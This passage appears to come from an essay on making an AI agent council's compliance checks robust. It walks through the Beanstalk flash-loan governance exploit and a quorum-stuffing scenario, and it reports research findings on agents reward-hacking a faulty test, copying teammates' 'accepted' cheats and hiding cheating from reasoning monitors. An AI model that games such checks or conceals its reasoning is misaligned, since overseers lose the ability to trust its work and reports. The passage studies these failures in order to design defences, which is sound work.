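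The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happens when a law is vague. As Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains, the US Civil Rights Act banned employment discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what it meant and measure their own compliance. Many set up equal opportunity offices and wrote policies, but these didn't always change whom they hired or promoted. Sociologists call this symbolic compliance. Edelman later argued that judges came to accept these offices and policies as evidence of compliance without asking whether they worked.

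Clauses 4 to 7 are at least as vague as that law. If the council's operator defines an adequate reply, chooses the judge and publishes the results, it is measuring its own compliance. Someone independent should approve the definitions, and affected parties such as the clinic should be able to comment on them. A court or city official could also mistake a "verified" mark on one part of a clause for proof that the council met the whole clause, which is another reason to word each finding narrowly.

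### A takeover that followed the rules

Beanstalk was a cryptocurrency project whose users voted on changes to its code. They got votes by depositing assets. A fast-track function carried out any proposal that was at least 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the votes.

*Flash loan governance vulnerability*, by Stephens, reports that on 16 April 2022 an attacker deposited enough to submit two proposals. One would donate $250,000 to a relief fund for Ukraine. The other would transfer the project's assets to the attacker, but voters couldn't read what it would do because it pointed to an address that didn't contain any code yet. A day later the attacker borrowed over $1 billion through a flash loan, which is taken out and repaid within a single transaction. The loan gave the attacker about 79% of the votes, enough to trigger the fast track. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. Stephens estimates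 the attacker's profit at about $80 million, and CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts it at $76 million.

The Beanstalk attack satisfied every condition in the code. The mistake was counting votes at the moment of execution, so assets deposited for a few seconds counted as much as assets deposited for months. A security firm had audited the code, but according to The Paypers' *Beanstalk reports USD 182 mln attack*, the audit took place before the project introduced the vulnerability. The council should therefore repeat its checks whenever somebody changes the procedure.

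Under the rules Beanstalk adopted afterwards, a vote counts only if the user held it when voting opened and still holds it. Five of nine human signers must also approve a proposal before it is carried out. Under Beanstalk's *BCM Process*, their job is to check that proposals are "truthfully represented", not to judge whether they are good. But the signers can pause the system without a vote, so this defence shifts some power from the code to nine people. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) proposes another defence, time-weighted voting, which takes into account how long people have held their tokens.

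These defences work against borrowed votes but not against people who really own a majority. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations that vote with tokens, notes that many such organisations have holders with enough tokens to take over. A majority could vote to divide the treasury among its own members.

The water council's quorum rule has a similar weakness. It counts the agents present at the vote, so somebody with access to the system could start four copies of Agent 1 under new names a minute earlier. To prevent this, the council can fix the list of members, with their model versions and prompts, when it gives notice:

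voters ⊆ members at notice

It should also finalize the full text of the repair plan before the vote, so that no agent approves a plan it can't read. Neither rule helps if five of the listed agents run the same model with the same prompt, because whoever wrote that prompt may control a majority.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

Agents can also learn from each other how to game a check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

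When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code. Software labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat often did not stop other agents from copying it. Adding to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. Warnings worked much better before the cheat was labelled accepted. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no label on the cheat, compared with 82% if it was labelled accepted.

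Vaid suggests that the label acts as permission and that the record also supplies a method. If the water council's archive included a staged meeting marked as passing, later agents could use it as a script and would know that it passes. So the council shouldn't show its agents which past meetings passed until an auditor has examined those meetings in depth.

Starting each repair with fresh agents may also help. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The council's agents would lose useful context, but they could still receive a list of earlier decisions and the reasons for them.

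The danger to a council may be smaller than these experiments suggest. Every task involved code and a test that no honest solution could pass, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Cheating also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

With the faulty test, cheating rose from 0% to 14% when agents saw six teammates fail without cheating. Similarly, if the council's monitor blocks every vote until someone whose email has bounced replies, the agents have a reason to invent a reply. They need a permitted way to report that they can't satisfy a clause, and a person who responds to those reports.

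### What the remedies cost

In a random deep audit, the auditor reads everything the agents read or wrote, including files outside the official trace, and then replays the decision. This would probably expose run B, because the auditor would find the shared file. If the auditor examines one decision in five, a council that stages ten meetings has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of having none of them audited.

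With 30 replays of each version and one objection per decision, 60 deep audits take 3,600 meetings, plus the auditor's time. The operator also has to store everything, including any patient information the clinic sent. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an audit trail contains the data it is supposed to protect. They suggest keeping basic records of the system's decisions widely available for audits and restricting the full contents to investigations.

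Replays are harder for agents to prepare for if the operator chooses them after the decision, because the agents don't know in advance which objection will be made stronger. The operator saves the agents' state at every meeting and, after the vote, uses a public random number to choose which meetings to replay and with which altered objections. But the results may arrive after the crew has closed the main, when the council can only apologise, compensate the clinic and change its procedure.

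Appeals bring in facts that no trace contains. The clinic knows whether the tanker delivered 2 bar, and it has a strong reason to report a shortfall. Appeals also test the audits. If 60 audits find nothing while three appeals succeed, the auditor is probably missing something. But people can appeal only if they know about the decision and have the time, which favours a clinic with an administrator over a tenant with two jobs.

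An appeal filed before the repair also has to delay it, at least briefly, to protect anyone. A brewery could exploit this by having an agent write hundreds of appeals. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the failures it examines. The council could combine appeals that raise the same point and let urgent repairs go ahead, but somebody has to decide which points are the same and which repairs are urgent.

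The remaining remedy is to keep some checks out of training. Rewarding agents for their compliance scores can teach them to follow steps in order, so it makes sense to train on clauses 1 to 3, where passing the check and following the rule are nearly the same. Training on clauses 4 to 7 is riskier. Vaid cites an experiment in which researchers added a monitor of the agents' reasoning to the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. In another experiment he cites, concealment occurred even when training penalised only the final actions, so keeping the monitor out of training does not fully protect against it.

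The drawback of this remedy is that the operator can't directly train away the faults that the reserved checks find. The checks can also influence development by accident. If the operator tries twenty versions of an agent and keeps the one that does best on the reserved replays, the operator has selected for passing those checks, much as training would.

Secrecy also conflicts with the reasons for having a written procedure. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that rules have to be public, because people can't follow rules they don't know. The clinic needs to know what the council owes it, and it can't dispute a secret test. Secrecy would also let a biased operator choose easy tests.

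The council can avoid most of this conflict by publishing the clauses, the standards and the kinds of test, and keeping only the exact test messages secret until it has used them. Before each meeting, the auditor can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test messages. When the auditor reveals the messages, anyone can confirm that nobody swapped them after seeing the decision. The clinic still has to wait for the details, and the auditor has to keep writing new messages, because future agents may have read the old ones.
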